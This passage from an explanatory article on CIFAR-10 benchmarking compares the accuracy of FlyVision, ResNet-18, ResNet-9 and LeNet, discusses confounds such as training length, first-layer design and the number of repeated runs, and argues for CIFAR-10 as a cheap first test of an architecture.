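| Training images | 45,000 | about 38,000 different ones, some repeated |
| Augmentation | small shifts and mirroring | small shifts and mirroring |
| Epochs | 100 | about 160 to 300 |
| Optimizer | AdamW | gradient descent with momentum |
| Combinations of settings tried | 1 | 30 in each run |
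| Test images | the official 10,000 | about 11,000, drawn afresh for each run |
| Score | one result | average of 30 runs |

The amount of data cannot explain the 11-point gap, since ResNet-9 had fewer distinct images to learn from. Different test images and seeds normally shift a score by a few tenths of a point. Longer training probably accounts for a point or two. In Khatti Dizabadi's *Empirical Ablation and Ensemble Optimization of a Convolutional Neural Network* (2026), another network's accuracy rose from 83.4% to 84.6% when training was doubled from 100 epochs to 200.

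The first layer is a more likely cause. This ResNet-18 has exactly as many weights as the standard ImageNet version with ten outputs, whose first filters are 7×7 pixels. The version usually adapted to CIFAR-10 has 3×3 first filters and 7,680 fewer weights. The ImageNet design also shrinks the image to a quarter of its width before the first residual block, so a CIFAR-10 image is reduced to an 8×8 grid there and to a single point by the last stage. Li and colleagues do not discuss this, and the number of weights does not prove that they kept the shrinking steps. But a first layer designed for large photographs also limited the performance of the 500 networks that Tuggener and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10.

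FlyVision is best compared with LeNet, which is similar in size and had nearly the same training recipe. FlyVision labelled 716 more test images correctly, which is good evidence that it makes better use of few weights than a design from the 1990s. Nobody has yet tested whether the fly's wiring is the reason by removing its features one at a time, which Li and colleagues propose as the next step. The table does not support the claim that FlyVision is nearly as accurate as a good ResNet-18. The second study also does not show that ResNet-9 is a better architecture than ResNet-18, because almost everything else differed too.

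Beyond CIFAR-10, larger versions of FlyVision reached 66.5% on ImageNet, where ResNet-18 reached 69.3%, and 63.8% on pictures of skin diseases, where ResNet-18 reached 66.2%. On chest X-rays, FlyVision did better, with 92.8% against 91.6%, a difference of 38 images. A large FlyVision has a third as many weights as ResNet-18, but the ImageNet experiments showed that it needs about four times as many operations per image because its stages run repeatedly. The CIFAR-10 table does not show this drawback.

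### A cheap first test

The best argument for CIFAR-10 in 2026 is that a careful experiment on it takes very little compute. Standard ResNet-18 training to 96% takes 7 minutes on one A100, according to Jordan's *cifar10 airbench*. At that rate, a researcher could compare two architectures of about that size, trying 30 combinations of settings for each and then training each ten times with its best combination, in 80 runs, or a little over nine hours on one card. *Experimental Analysis of Neural Network-Based Image Classification on the CIFAR-10 Dataset* (Erkek, Balci and Halay, 2026) likewise calls repeated seeds a modest demand on this dataset, even for a teaching laboratory, though its own network was trained only once, for ten epochs, and peaked at 74.8%.

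CIFAR-10's long history also helps researchers catch errors they could miss on a new dataset, which has no earlier results for comparison. So many people have trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 that a researcher who gets a baseline of 83% can tell it is too low and look for the fault before running larger experiments.

But because CIFAR-10 experiments need little compute, weak ones are also easy to publish. Khatti Dizabadi made 15 changes to one network and its training, tested each once on 5,000 images, and found that longer training helped more reliably than redesigning the layers. The best redesign reached 84.5% and the best longer run 84.6%, a difference well within the sampling margin of ±1 point for 5,000 images at about that accuracy. The final system, which combined three networks and used all the training data, reached 89.2%, still below the 90% that Maxout had passed in 2013. Khatti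 Dizabadi acknowledges that the study did not repeat runs or compare the results with ResNets, and that the findings may not hold on other datasets.

More runs would solve only part of this problem. With Jordan's fast program, 133 runs are enough to detect an improvement of 0.02 points, and they take 7.3 minutes. No other image benchmark offers that much precision for so little money, but the runs measure only the effect on CIFAR-10. Alternating flip improved CIFAR-10 accuracy in every setting Jordan tried, far too consistently to be chance. On ImageNet, it helped when the training images were lightly cropped, but made no significant difference with the heavier cropping that is common there.
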